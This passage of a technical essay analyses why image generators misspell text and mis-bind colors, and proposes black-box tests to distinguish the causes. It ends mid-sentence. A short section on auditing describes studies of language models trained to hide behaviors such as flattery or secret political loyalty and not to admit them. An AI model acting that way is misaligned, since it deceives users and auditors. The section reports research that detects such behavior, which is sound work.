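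The Qwen team attribute Qwen-Image's spelling mainly to its training data and the order in which they used it. They started with pictures with little or no text, then added short texts and eventually whole paragraphs. About 27% of the training pictures were designs such as posters, slides and user interfaces. Another 5% were synthetic pictures of text that an ordinary program had drawn with correct letters. These showed text on plain backgrounds, on objects such as paper or wooden boards, or in slide and interface templates filled with new words. The captions included the visible text word for word.

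This plan addresses several suspected causes of misspelling at once. Captions that quote the text identify the word in each picture, and synthetic pictures supply characters that are rare in web images. But the report doesn't include a version trained on the same pictures in random order, or one trained without the synthetic pictures, so the separate effects are unknown.

The team did test one part of the system separately, the autoencoder. They kept an existing encoder unchanged and retrained only its decoder for still images, using pictures with a lot of text. On a test set of similar pictures, reconstruction accuracy rose from 26.8 to 36.6 decibels, which means the squared pixel error fell to about a tenth. Evidently, much of the detail in small letters had survived compression, but the old decoder had not reproduced it.

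LongCat-Image addresses the text encoder's lack of access to individual letters by splitting any quoted part of a prompt into single characters. It tokenizes the rest as usual. If a prompt asks for a sign that reads "BAKERY", that word reaches the encoder as six tokens, while the word "apple" outside the quoted text can remain a single token. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* states that this let the model learn to write from less data and in less time, without a separate encoder for letters, but gives no figures for the effect.

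LongCat-Image draws Chinese characters more accurately than Qwen-Image, especially rare ones. On a test of 8,105 characters, one per picture, it drew 90.7% correctly, compared with 56.6% for Qwen-Image. Among the 1,605 rarest, the scores were 70.3% and 6.1%. Both generators use Qwen2.5-VL as their encoder, so the gap can't come from the encoder itself.

But the character tokenizer is only one of the remaining differences. The LongCat team generated over 10 million synthetic pictures of text and showed the model more examples of whichever characters it was getting wrong. Later, they rewarded it for text that OCR software could read. In the test, the model also draws one character at a time, so the tokenizer has no longer word to split. Splitting could still have helped during training, since the model would have received each character separately instead of inside larger tokens. But the extra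 training on rare characters seems more likely to have caused most of the gap. The team also admit that their model is less reliable with sequences of several characters, which they blame on a shortage of real pictures containing text.

Spelling and binding again improved separately. LongCat-Image had a large lead on rare characters but scored 73% on binding, below Qwen-Image's 77%. Among the closed generators in the earlier table, Seedream 3.0 has the highest binding score and the lowest score for several English texts.

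### Do discrete tokens help?

OpenAI's gains may also come from using discrete image tokens, which could help a generator combine words, objects and colors much as word tokens help a language model. OpenAI says that its earlier GPT Image models produce image tokens, but doesn't say whether these are discrete codes like Parti's. A controlled study, *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, provides evidence against this explanation. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained small generators that differ in a few design choices and tested them on combinations missing from the training data.

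In the simplest experiment, each picture showed a single circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The training pictures contained four of the eight combinations: large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. Of the other four, three differ from a training combination in only one property. The hardest, a small blue triangle, differs from every training combination in at least two. Classifiers then checked whether each generated picture had the right shape, color and size.

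The study mainly compares a DiT, a standard diffusion transformer, with MaskGIT, which predicts discrete codes. MaskGIT starts with every position hidden, predicts them all at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and repeats the process for the rest. It can fill in the bottom right corner before the top left, and each prediction can use finished parts on every side. Its failures are therefore not evidence about generators that work from left to right, so the researchers also trained two models that do.

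| Model | Input | Training combinations | One property new | Two properties new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Exact properties | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| DiT | CLIP vectors of full descriptions | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| DiT | CLIP vectors, some properties omitted in training | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| MaskGIT | Exact properties | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |
| MaskGIT | CLIP vectors of full descriptions | 84.1% | 52.0% | 1.6% |
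| Left-to-right, discrete codes | Exact properties | 86.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| Left-to-right, continuous values | Exact properties | 90.2% | 64.1% | 46.9% |

When given exact properties, DiT drew the small blue triangle almost every time and MaskGIT almost never did. MaskGIT still failed when Farid and colleagues changed its learning rate, depth, batch size and training time. The two left-to-right models share their architecture and training data, but the one that predicts continuous values did far better than the other. It still did worse than DiT, but it also differs from DiT in its training loss, so the remaining gap doesn't isolate the effect of working from left to right.

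Two intermediate designs help locate the cause. MAR hides and fills in parts of the picture as MaskGIT does, but predicts continuous values with a diffusion loss. MAR handled new combinations well, so the hiding isn't the problem. GIVT predicts continuous values without diffusion and already showed most of the improvement over MaskGIT. DiT also did well with an autoencoder that had learned to use a codebook, so the harm seems to come from training a model to predict the code numbers themselves.

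One possible reason is that code numbers have no natural order or distance. When the correct code stands for a red patch, the usual training loss penalizes a code for slightly darker red as much as one for blue. With continuous values, the loss penalizes a near miss less, which may help the model learn color as a property separate from shape. Farid and colleagues suspect something similar but say they can only speculate about the mechanism. In support of the idea, adding a second training goal with continuous targets improved MaskGIT on new combinations and separated the neurons for different properties. Switching off the color neurons in the modified model cut accuracy by 38 points when color varied and by 5 points when shape varied. In ordinary MaskGIT, the drops were 18 and 15 points.

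The study is evidence against crediting OpenAI's gains to discrete tokens, because those tokens made new combinations harder in otherwise similar models. But Janus-Pro predicts discrete codes and still passes 66% of GenEval's two-color prompts, so enough data or size may make up for the disadvantage. The study's simple pictures also contain only one object each, so no color can land on the wrong object. That makes the test closer to drawing silver grass, where the generator has to depart from the color it usually gives grass, than to keeping an apple's red off a bag.

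The results for incomplete descriptions fit the evidence on captions. When training descriptions sometimes left out a property, DiT's success with the small blue triangle fell from 48.4% to 1.6%, even though the test prompts named all three properties. In this experiment, incomplete captions lowered success on the hardest combination about as much as discrete codes did.

### The case for one model of text and images

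OpenAI's account emphasizes training one model on images and text together, rather than using discrete tokens. None of the ablations above tests this idea, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. In Qwen-Image, the vision-language encoder stays fixed while the diffusion network learns to draw, so mistakes in the pictures never change how the encoder represents a prompt. A single model can adjust how it represents prompts as it learns to draw. It may also be able to use everything it has learned from text while it draws.

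This should help most with prompts that require knowledge or reasoning. On TIIF, GPT Image 1 had its largest lead over Qwen-Image on such prompts. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* reports scores on WISE, a test of world knowledge, of 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-4o generator, 0.65 for LongCat-Image and 0.62 for Qwen-Image. The strongest closed generators are also far ahead of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on GenOlympiad's difficult prompts, although that model dates from 2024.

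The same WISE table, however, weakens the argument. It groups GPT-4o with other unified models, which handle both text and images, and most of those score poorly (Janus-Pro gets 0.35). Seedream 4.0, which the table lists as an ordinary text-to-image model, scores 0.78. Combining text and images in one model therefore isn't enough to produce GPT-4o's result, and a system can come close without it. Some of GPT-4o's score may also come from reasoning before the drawing stage.

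Better captions are the most likely contributor to OpenAI's gains in binding, since they more than doubled a diffusion model's score in a controlled test. Betker and colleagues had used them at OpenAI two years before the first GPT Image model, so the company very likely kept them. The most likely contributors to the gains in spelling are a stronger language encoder and much more training in rendering text. Prompt rewriting, planning, checking and training on feedback about finished pictures could help with both.

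Generating images from left to right might also help, as Gabriel Goh suggested, but Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image have largely overcome both kinds of error without it. No one outside the companies has published a controlled test of left-to-right generation, or of a single model for text and images, at the scale of the GPT Image models.

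## Does the absence of an error show that its mechanism is absent?

Correct pictures show that a generator lacks the mechanism behind Stable Diffusion's errors only if that mechanism would cause visible mistakes in this generator, on the prompts in the test. The tempting argument leaves this condition out:

1. Leakage causes binding errors.
2. This generator makes few binding errors.
3. So this generator has no leakage.

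"Leakage" here has to mean that an attribute spreads inside the network, for example from "red" into the vector for "bag", whether or not it shows in the picture. Otherwise the conclusion would just repeat the second premise.

The first premise comes from experiments on Stable Diffusion, where leakage makes errors more likely. The conclusion follows only if we assume something stronger, that this generator would make many errors on these prompts if it had leakage. That assumption may be false. The rest of the network may outweigh the leakage, as when a high attention score for "green" hides the red in the vector for "bag". The prompts may be too easy for leakage to cause many errors. Another part of the system may rewrite the prompt beforehand or reject a bad picture afterwards.

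Even in Stable Diffusion, a mechanism that can cause an error doesn't reliably cause it. CLIP computes the same vectors each time it encodes a given prompt, so any red in the vector for "bag" is there whatever the starting noise. Yet among the pictures Feng and colleagues collected that contained both objects, more than half showed both in the right colors. Flux.1-dev is a clearer case, because rewriting the prompts, without changing the model, removed most of its errors on GenEval.

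### Three meanings of "absent"

"The mechanism is absent" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| What is absent | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The component | The generator has no CLIP encoder | The company's documentation, or the weights |
| The operation | No red reaches the vector for "bag", and no region of the bag reads the word "red" | Measurements and interventions inside the network |
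| The susceptibility | There is no number of objects at which colors start to swap | Correct pictures at every level of difficulty |

A generator can lack a particular component and still perform the operation that causes an error. DeepFloyd IF doesn't use CLIP, yet its colors leak too. The same could also be true of a generator that uses a large language model to read the prompt. GPT-style language models have a causal mask, as CLIP's text encoder does, so the vector for "bag" can still take in information from an earlier "red". If the model then produces image tokens, those tokens attend to the words of the prompt, and a token for the bag can attend to the wrong word.

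Any good generator almost certainly mixes information between words, because otherwise it couldn't attach "green" to "bag". A more realistic explanation for the missing errors is that the mixing has become more selective. LLaMa3's last layer drew on the wrong adjective much less often than CLIP's, so a language model may well mix words in the same way but with far fewer mistakes. Correct pictures are consistent with this explanation, but also with a generator that mixes words badly and corrects the mistakes later.

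The claim that a generator isn't susceptible to an error is the closest to what a tester can observe, but it is also the broadest. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image handled most of GenEval 2's shortest prompts but failed almost all of the longest, and a test that stopped at two colored objects would have missed most of this weakness. A generator can also remain susceptible after the operation that originally caused the error is gone. Even if its text vectors didn't mix up the objects' colors, it could still copy red from a neighboring apple while drawing the bag.

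### What a hundred correct pictures can show

An example with invented error rates shows how far correct pictures can narrow the possibilities. Suppose a tester gives a closed generator 100 prompts with two colored objects each and finds no binding errors. If each picture has an independent chance $r$ of an error, the probability of this result is

$$P(\text{no errors in 100}) = (1-r)^{100}.$$

| Hypothesis | Invented error rate | Probability of no errors in 100 |
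|---|---|---|
| Leakage is absent | 1% | 0.37 |
| Leakage is present but compensated | 3% | 0.048 |
| Leakage is present and uncompensated | 60% | About $10^{-40}$ |

The first rate isn't zero because a generator without leakage could still make binding errors for other reasons.

The result practically rules out strong, uncompensated leakage. But it favors absence over compensation by only about 8 to 1, and a single error among the hundred pictures would have reduced this to 2.5 to 1. The final odds also depend on how likely each explanation seemed beforehand. Someone who initially thought compensation four times as likely as absence, perhaps because OpenAI documents prompt rewriting and output checking, would end up at about 2 to 1 in favor of absence.

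More pictures would help if these rates were known. If all 300 pictures were correct, the ratio would exceed 450 to 1. But if compensation also brings the error rate down to 1%, the ratio is 1 to 1 no matter how many pictures the tester collects.

No one outside the company knows how well the compensation works. Suppose its error rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 10%. The probability of no errors in 100 pictures is then 0.099 on average, and the ratio falls from 8 to 1 to less than 4 to 1. With 300 correct pictures, it falls to about 1.5 to 1, because so long a run without errors is also unlikely at a rate of 1%. A larger test measures the error rate more precisely but doesn't show why it is low.

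### Perfect answers from a flawed method

Researchers have found a case of "present but compensated" in much simpler networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59, the way hours wrap around at 12, so that 40 + 30 = 11. The networks learned to place the numbers around circles, but didn't all use the circles in the same way.

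Some networks used what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, which adds the two numbers' angles. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers and works out the answer from that point's direction from the center. The Pizza algorithm is weak when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because the halfway point is then close to the center and its direction is hard to determine.

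When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network only one of its six circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With all six, it got 100%, so a tester could try all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers without finding an error. Every circle still has the weakness, but the circles compensate for one another because each arranges the numbers differently. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. In the terms used above, this network has the faulty operation but no susceptibility.

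The two algorithms did differ in the scores that each network computes for every candidate answer before choosing one. In the Pizza network, the correct answer's score depended strongly on how far apart the two inputs were, while in the Clock network it did not. Someone who could see these scores could therefore tell the networks apart even though their answers were identical. Image APIs normally return only the finished picture, but a picture contains much more detail than a single number, so a faint red tint on a correctly green bag might be a comparable clue to the mechanism.

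The two networks have the same mechanism or different ones depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are two versions of one procedure, because both combine partial information about the sum in the same way despite their low-level differences. Similarly, if a region of the bag gets information from the word "red" through cross-attention in one image generator and through joint attention in another, one can reasonably call this one mechanism or two. A claim that a mechanism is absent therefore has to specify which level of description it uses.

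### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with infants and animals, whose behavior can be a poor guide to what they know. Their solution is to distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability a system has, from performance, what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect objects to fall but lack the motor control to act on that expectation. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the same distinction to machines.

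An image generator can also have an ability that doesn't show in its pictures. The text-trained version of Janus-Pro chose usable tokens for many words that its decoder then made illegible, so someone who judged it by the signs in its pictures would have underestimated how well it could spell.

A generator can draw a banana yellow just because most bananas in its training images are yellow. The picture is right, but it isn't evidence that the generator can bind colors to objects.

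Firestone still considers behavior informative, and a failure becomes stronger evidence of a missing ability once researchers have removed the superficial explanations for it. One of the paper's examples concerns nine image-recognition networks that learned to judge whether one shape was inside another but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and the networks and the people had the same two answers to choose from, so a real inability is the most likely explanation. Success can become stronger evidence of an ability in the same way, as when a generator draws silver grass, which habit can't explain.

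But even proof that a generator can pair colors with objects correctly wouldn't show that leakage is absent. CLIP's text vector contains enough information to identify which color belongs to which object, yet Stable Diffusion still mixes the colors up. A generator can have the right pairings and still let the wrong color leak through. Whether the wrong color appears depends on whether the pairings or the leakage has more influence on the picture.

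### How much do outsiders lose by not seeing inside?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A failure may exist even if none of the queries reveals it. Testers who can only send queries also can't study the system's parts separately, so they can't tell whether a filter or the model itself produced a good result. With an image generator, they can't separate the effects of the network that draws the image from those of the steps around it.

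Examining a model's internal states gives a different kind of evidence that a mechanism is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may flatter its users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal states whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any set of neutral answers. For binding, the equivalent would be finding that no classifier can recover "red" from the vector for "bag". Correct pictures of green bags can't establish this, because red could be present in the vector without visibly affecting the picture.

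In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue for outside tests, which they compare to crash-testing a car. They note that models built with the same training data, training method or architecture can still behave differently, so only tests of the finished model show how it will behave. By this reasoning, we would learn more about a closed generator's colors from a good set of pictures than from knowing that it has no CLIP encoder. Black-box tests also work on any design, so a tester can use the same prompts after a company replaces its model.

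The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for an audit but not always enough, and suggest adding information from related open models or from a system's output probabilities. Their argument is strongest for claims about what a system does, such as "this generator rarely swaps colors." Casper and colleagues have the better case on claims about causes and about failures that ordinary tests miss, such as "this generator has no leakage."

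Experiments on language models give some support to those who trust outside tests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit them. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. With its best black-box tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. None of the tools that read or altered the models' internal states did as well. But the investigator only had to name the behavior, which it could do without knowing what produced it.

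A second experiment, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the question of mechanism. The researchers trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, which might depend on, for example, three of the ten facts in each question. An AI agent then had to predict a model's further answers from ten examples. If the model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, its explanations helped at least as much as any tool for examining its internals. If it gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the output improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Most other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. A picture comes with no explanation of how the generator made it, so image generators resemble the models that gave no explanation, where internal access helped a little.

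These results may not carry over to image generators, whose errors nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether a tool's success with planted behaviors extends to naturally occurring ones. A tool's usefulness can also depend on the target. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three internal tools helped an AI auditor investigate planted racial biases, but one of them made the auditor worse at uncovering an age bias. The research on Stable Diffusion is more direct evidence about the causes of binding errors, and internal access was essential to it. Zhuang and colleagues found that the color of an apple depends mostly on the vectors at the end of the prompt. They did this by replacing those vectors, which no choice of prompt could have done.

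Even full access to a network doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of the network could reproduce its behavior perfectly on their own. Two incompatible algorithms also passed a demanding test, which requires that changing a step of the algorithm always have the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons.

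So there may be no unique answer to which algorithm this generator uses, even for someone with the weights. Narrower questions can still have one. For example, a researcher can replace the vector for "bag" with a clean one and see whether the red patches disappear, without needing a complete account of the network.

Outsiders can partly make up for the lack of access by studying open models instead. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) says that outside investigators are often in this position and warns that their conclusions deserve less confidence. Still, Casper and colleagues note that attacks developed on open language models, with full access to the weights, also worked against the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2. An open model can therefore help predict how a closed one will fail, but the two may fail for different reasons.

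### When two generators make the same error

Inferring a shared mechanism from a shared error is just as risky. Suppose a closed generator draws red patches on a green bag. Stable Diffusion does this when its text encoder contaminates the vector for "bag", but the closed generator's patches may have a different cause.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this fallacy, called affirming the consequent, in arguments that a neural network works like the brain because its outputs match human data. They compare two clocks that look the same and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on digital electronics. Both clocks could also run five minutes slow, one because of a dirty gear and the other because of a faulty circuit. Janus-Pro, a real example, has no CLIP encoder but still puts colors on the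 wrong objects, so its version of this familiar error must have at least a partly different cause.

Binding colors well also doesn't show that a generator has whatever feature someone believes good binding requires. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case in machine vision, where feedback connections may be unnecessary for a task that researchers had thought required them. Qwen-Image shows that good binding doesn't require left-to-right generation.

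*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) says that the usual remedy for a black box is to bring in other information about what is inside. For closed generators, this includes the token counts in OpenAI's price list and the company's statement that its 2025 model was autoregressive. Such information can make one explanation more plausible before anyone looks at a picture.

An error that several mechanisms can produce can still be good evidence for one of them if the others would rarely produce it. A sign that reads "fighted" suggests that the encoder had no access to letters, because in experiments by Liu and colleagues only the T5 generators made that kind of mistake. Red patches on a green bag are much weaker evidence for any one mechanism, because a contaminated vector, attention to the wrong word, a color copied from the apple, or a bad plan could produce them.

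## Which outside tests could tell the mechanisms apart?

Outside tests can sometimes tell mechanisms apart if they examine which mistakes a generator makes, and when, rather than how often it succeeds. Researchers have published pieces of such tests, but apparently nobody has checked that a full set works on open models and then run it on a closed generator. Two early attempts to infer GPT-4o's design from its pictures focused instead on what kind of network produced the pixels.

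### Guessing the architecture from finished pictures

Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-ImgEval*, trained a classifier to recognize how a generator turns its internal representation into a picture. The classifier learned to separate 10,000 pictures made by a next-scale autoregressive generator from 10,000 made by a diffusion decoder, using the same GenEval prompts for both sets. It consistently labeled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion-made. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o probably has an autoregressive transformer followed by a diffusion decoder, as in the diagram on OpenAI's whiteboard.

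This assumes that the classifier learned traces of diffusion in general. It may instead have learned features specific to two generators, such as their sharpness or usual colors. In their account of the test, Yan and colleagues don't name the two generators or give the classifier's accuracy. A simple check would be to run the classifier on pictures from other generators with published designs and count the correct labels.

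The classifier also had only two possible answers. Janus-Pro, which predicts codes row by row and has an ordinary codebook decoder, fits neither, but the classifier would still have to put its pictures in one group or the other. And the label may reflect a later processing step. Yan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's pictures go through a step that enlarges and sharpens them, because the system returned sharp pictures even when they asked for blurry ones. If that step uses diffusion, the classifier could be right about the last step and wrong about the generator. (Their other evidence for such a step is shaky. They give the accuracy of a detector of enlargement traces as 99% in the text and 78% in a table.)

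Lin and colleagues, who measured how much text visual tokenizers lose, also gave GPT-4o pictures of text too distorted to read and asked it to recreate them exactly. It returned readable sentences, whereas three other image editors left the text illegible. When asked to read the distorted originals, GPT-4o produced text that closely matched the sentences it had drawn. Lin and colleagues infer from this behavior that GPT-4o uses a single autoregressive model to both interpret and draw pictures.

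The experiment is good evidence that something with a language model's knowledge interprets the picture before the drawing starts. But the drawing could still use diffusion. A chat model could read the distorted page, make up plausible text and pass it to a diffusion generator. Lin and colleagues originally wrote that such precise control of text is hard in diffusion models, but they dropped this claim in a later version.

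Their measurements also show that GPT-4o redraws a picture when asked to copy it. On movie posters, its copies were less accurate pixel by pixel than those from Janus-Pro's tokenizer (17.8 decibels against 25.3), but only 2% of the characters were wrong, compared with 66% for the tokenizer. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Janus-Pro test covers only the tokenizer and the GPT-4o test a whole system that can read a title and write it again.

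This weakens another inference in *GPT-ImgEval*. Yan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o uses continuous image tokens. Their evidence is that it can't return a picture unchanged, whereas discrete tokenizers, they say, reconstruct pictures well. Lin and colleagues mostly found the opposite in their tests. In any case, a system that redraws the picture will change it, whichever kind of token it uses.

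The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because both propose an autoregressive transformer and a hybrid generator would satisfy the main claim of each. They disagree about the last stage. Lin and colleagues think a next-scale tokenizer is more likely than a diffusion decoder because it suits a language model better. When the classifier was used to compare nearly the same two options, the classifier's result favored diffusion, which is weak evidence but at least comes from a test. OpenAI's token counts also fit a next-scale design poorly, because that design needs tokens for every coarser version of the picture as well as for the full grid.

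Even if the classifier identified the decoder with certainty, that wouldn't explain binding. Two hybrid generators could have the same diffusion decoder but different plans, one with a red apple and a green bag, and the other with a bag that is already partly red. The classifier would label both generators' pictures as diffusion-made. The decoder matters more for spelling, since a new decoder made many of Janus-Pro's words legible without changing any tokens.

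### From success to signatures

Researchers who compare the minds of animals, people and machines can often explain one behavior in several ways. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues distinguish success testing from signature testing. Success testing measures whether the subject solves a problem, while signature testing identifies characteristic errors and biases that reveal how the subject processes information.

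GenEval is a success test, whereas a signature test is a black-box test for an error pattern that only one of the rival mechanisms predicts. The tester first needs to know what each mechanism predicts, because a pattern they all predict can't distinguish them.

### Swapping the order of the objects

A tester can compare images generated from "a red apple and a green bag" with images from "a green bag and a red apple". If earlier words contaminate later ones, as CLIP's causal mask allows, color errors should fall mostly on whichever object comes second. If the generator is just worse at drawing bags, the errors should fall on the bag in both versions.

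*A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) describes a similar test on 400 prompts that each named two animals. Both animals appeared in only about 12% of the pictures. When just one appeared, it was the first animal in the prompt 2.3 times as often as the second. After the researchers swapped the names, the new first animal appeared alone about 2.2 times as often as the other, so the effect followed word order. But this test counted missing animals, so a binding test would also need to check colors in pictures that contain both objects.

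An order effect has more than one possible cause. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) cites evidence that text encoders give extra weight to objects that come early in a prompt, and that training captions reinforce this because they usually describe larger objects first. An encoder without a causal mask could learn the same bias. To keep order from affecting its binding scores, the paper uses prompts such as "a red strawberry and another object", which give only one object a color.

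Word order can also affect where the objects go. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) studies this link, using prompts such as "The director is standing and the model is sitting". It reverses the order and checks whether each person still has the right pose or the two have swapped. If a generator tends to put the first object on the left and draws each row from left to right, it also draws that object first. An order effect could then come from the drawing order rather than the text encoder. Stating the positions in the prompt, and varying them separately from the word order, would help separate these explanations.

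The test is also weaker with closed systems. Many language models have a causal mask, as CLIP does, so an order effect wouldn't point specifically to CLIP. And if a rewriter puts both versions of the prompt into the same order before the image model receives them, the test won't show an order effect.

### Asking for unusual colors

Unusual colors can separate leakage from habit, as long as an object's usual color doesn't appear elsewhere in the prompt. If the prompt is "a red banana and a yellow car", a yellow banana could result from either. With "a blue banana and a purple car", a purple banana suggests leakage and a yellow one suggests habit.

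The tester should record which wrong color appears as well as the number of errors. Partial errors, such as a blue banana with purple patches, are also useful, but a pass-or-fail score would discard them.

Even a clear sign of habit doesn't show whether the habit comes from the text encoder or the image network. A prompt rewriter may also respond to the unusual request by adding "not yellow", which would make the habit look weaker than it is.

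### Adding objects until binding fails

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest published example of a signature test for image generators. Campbell and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, and Google's Parti and Muse. Their idea came from human vision, where people who judge a scene too quickly to attend to each object in turn sometimes combine one object's color with another's shape. They suspected that these models make similar errors because the objects share internal resources and interfere with one another.

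In one experiment, researchers asked the four generators for one to ten examples of a food or an animal, and people counted how many appeared. Accuracy was very high for one to five objects and fell sharply from six onward. That limit is close to the number of objects people can take in at a glance.

Counting is a different task from binding, though, and counting errors may have another cause. *DifFRACT* traced how a diffusion model processes numbers. For "three apples", the internal feature for "three" was the main one active. For "five apples", features for every number from two to eight were active, along with one for "several". The model's text side may therefore never represent "five" precisely, which could explain counting errors without any interference between the apples. This explanation is also uncertain, because amplifying the feature for a number didn't reliably produce that number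 of objects.

A large number in a prompt can convey little about how many objects to draw. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested five open models with requests for up to thirty objects. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing a large number changed the picture about as much as changing the random seed, which sets the generator's random choices. In FLUX.1-dev, it changed the picture somewhat more than changing the seed did.

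A binding test can avoid number words by listing the objects, as in "a red apple, a green bag and a blue cup", and then extending the list to four objects and then five. It should measure errors per object, because longer prompts have more chances to fail even without interference. If the objects do interfere with each other, the error rate per object should also rise.

*SANEval* (2026) comes closest to repeating this on newer generators. It tests six models, including two closed ones, Google's Imagen 4.0 Ultra and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. The table shows average scores.

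| Attribute | One object | More than ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Shape | 0.37 | 0.13 |

If an image counted as a success only when every object was right, a success rate of 62% for one object would fall below 1% for ten. The scores therefore seem to give partial credit, and they decline as interference predicts. The models scored similarly with one object but differed by a factor of three with the most objects, so testing only prompts with few objects would have missed most of the difference.

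But crowding also makes each object smaller, and so harder to draw and harder for the automatic judge to recognize. The color score of 0.62 for a single object is suspiciously low for good generators, since even SDXL scores 0.85 on GenEval's version of this task. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When *SANEval* removed the judge's synonym handling, the overall binding score fell from 0.45 to 0.19.

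### Making the objects more alike

Interference should depend on what the objects have in common as well as how many there are. Campbell and colleagues measure this overlap by counting "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet. A network that keeps track of the features but loses their pairings could easily produce a yellow X.

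People counted the errors that the four generators made on prompts with different numbers of triplets. The prompts with the most triplets produced the most errors, as interference predicts. Habit alone would not produce this pattern if all the prompts used equally familiar combinations.

Campbell and colleagues pooled the four generators, so we can learn little from the result about which architectures have the problem. Separate results for Parti, which is autoregressive, and DALL-E 3, which uses diffusion, would have been very informative. Campbell and colleagues also plot the generators' errors only against the number of triplets. Scenes with more objects can contain more triplets, so some of the increase may come from the extra objects. Nobody appears to have repeated the triplet test on the closed generators of 2025 and 2026.

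A better version would hold the number of objects constant. For example, "a green cup, a green ball and a yellow ball" contains a triplet, while "a green cup, a red ball and a yellow hat" doesn't. Similar objects are also easier for a judge to confuse, so people should examine each object separately, without seeing the prompt.

Campbell and colleagues take binding errors as evidence that the network builds its representations from shared parts. If it had a separate representation for every combination, such as one for "red square" and another for "green circle", the objects wouldn't interfere with each other. But the network then couldn't easily handle a combination it hadn't learned.

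The tests for similarity and unusual colors are therefore more useful together than separately. A generator that handles many similar objects but fails to draw silver grass may rely on learned combinations. One that draws silver grass easily but confuses similar objects probably combines shared parts and sometimes pairs them incorrectly. If a generator does well on both tests, it may keep objects separate reliably, or other parts of the system may be correcting its errors.

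### Real words and random letters

A spelling test can compare real words with random strings of the same length, such as "exquisite" and "tqxeusiei". Several explanations of misspelling predict different results on this test.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The encoder has no access to letters | The same word is wrong in nearly every picture, often with a plausible spelling such as "fighted" |
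| The image network drops or repeats letters | Errors vary between pictures and increase with length for both kinds of string |
| The generator relies on familiar words | Random strings are harder and tend to turn into real words |
| The decoder loses fine detail | Small letters fail and large ones succeed, whatever the word |

Matching the number of tokens would also help, but testers can't do this without knowing the generator's tokenizer. The test should include several pictures of each string so that testers can tell whether an error happens every time or only sometimes.

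The choice of judge is a particular problem here. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o transcribed fluent sentences from pictures that contained no legible text. Such a judge might read a misspelled "BAKRERY" as "BAKERY" or a correctly drawn random string as a word. People who copy the letters one at a time, without knowing the requested text, would be safer judges.

### A worked design

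The design below combines word order with typical and unusual colors. It is a proposal, since no published study appears to have run it on a closed generator. The example uses a banana as the target object, with these four conditions:

| | Banana first | Banana second |
|---|---|---|
| Typical colors | "a yellow banana and a red strawberry" | "a red strawberry and a yellow banana" |
| Unusual colors | "a blue banana and a purple strawberry" | "a purple strawberry and a blue banana" |

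For each picture, a judge records whether the banana has the requested color and, if not, what color it has. With unusual colors, the possible mechanisms make different predictions:

| Mechanism | When errors should increase | Likely wrong color |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier words contaminate later ones | When the banana comes second | Purple |
| The generator falls back on habit | When the colors are unusual, in either order | Yellow |
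| Patches copy the color of their neighbors | When the two objects are close together | Purple |
| The end-of-text and padding embeddings mix the objects | In either order and at any distance | Purple |

As the last two rows show, the prompts should also vary the distance between the objects. Otherwise, color copied from a neighboring patch would look the same as color mixed into the end of the prompt.

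Suppose the true error rates are 2% with the banana first and 6% with it second. The number of pictures needed per condition is approximately

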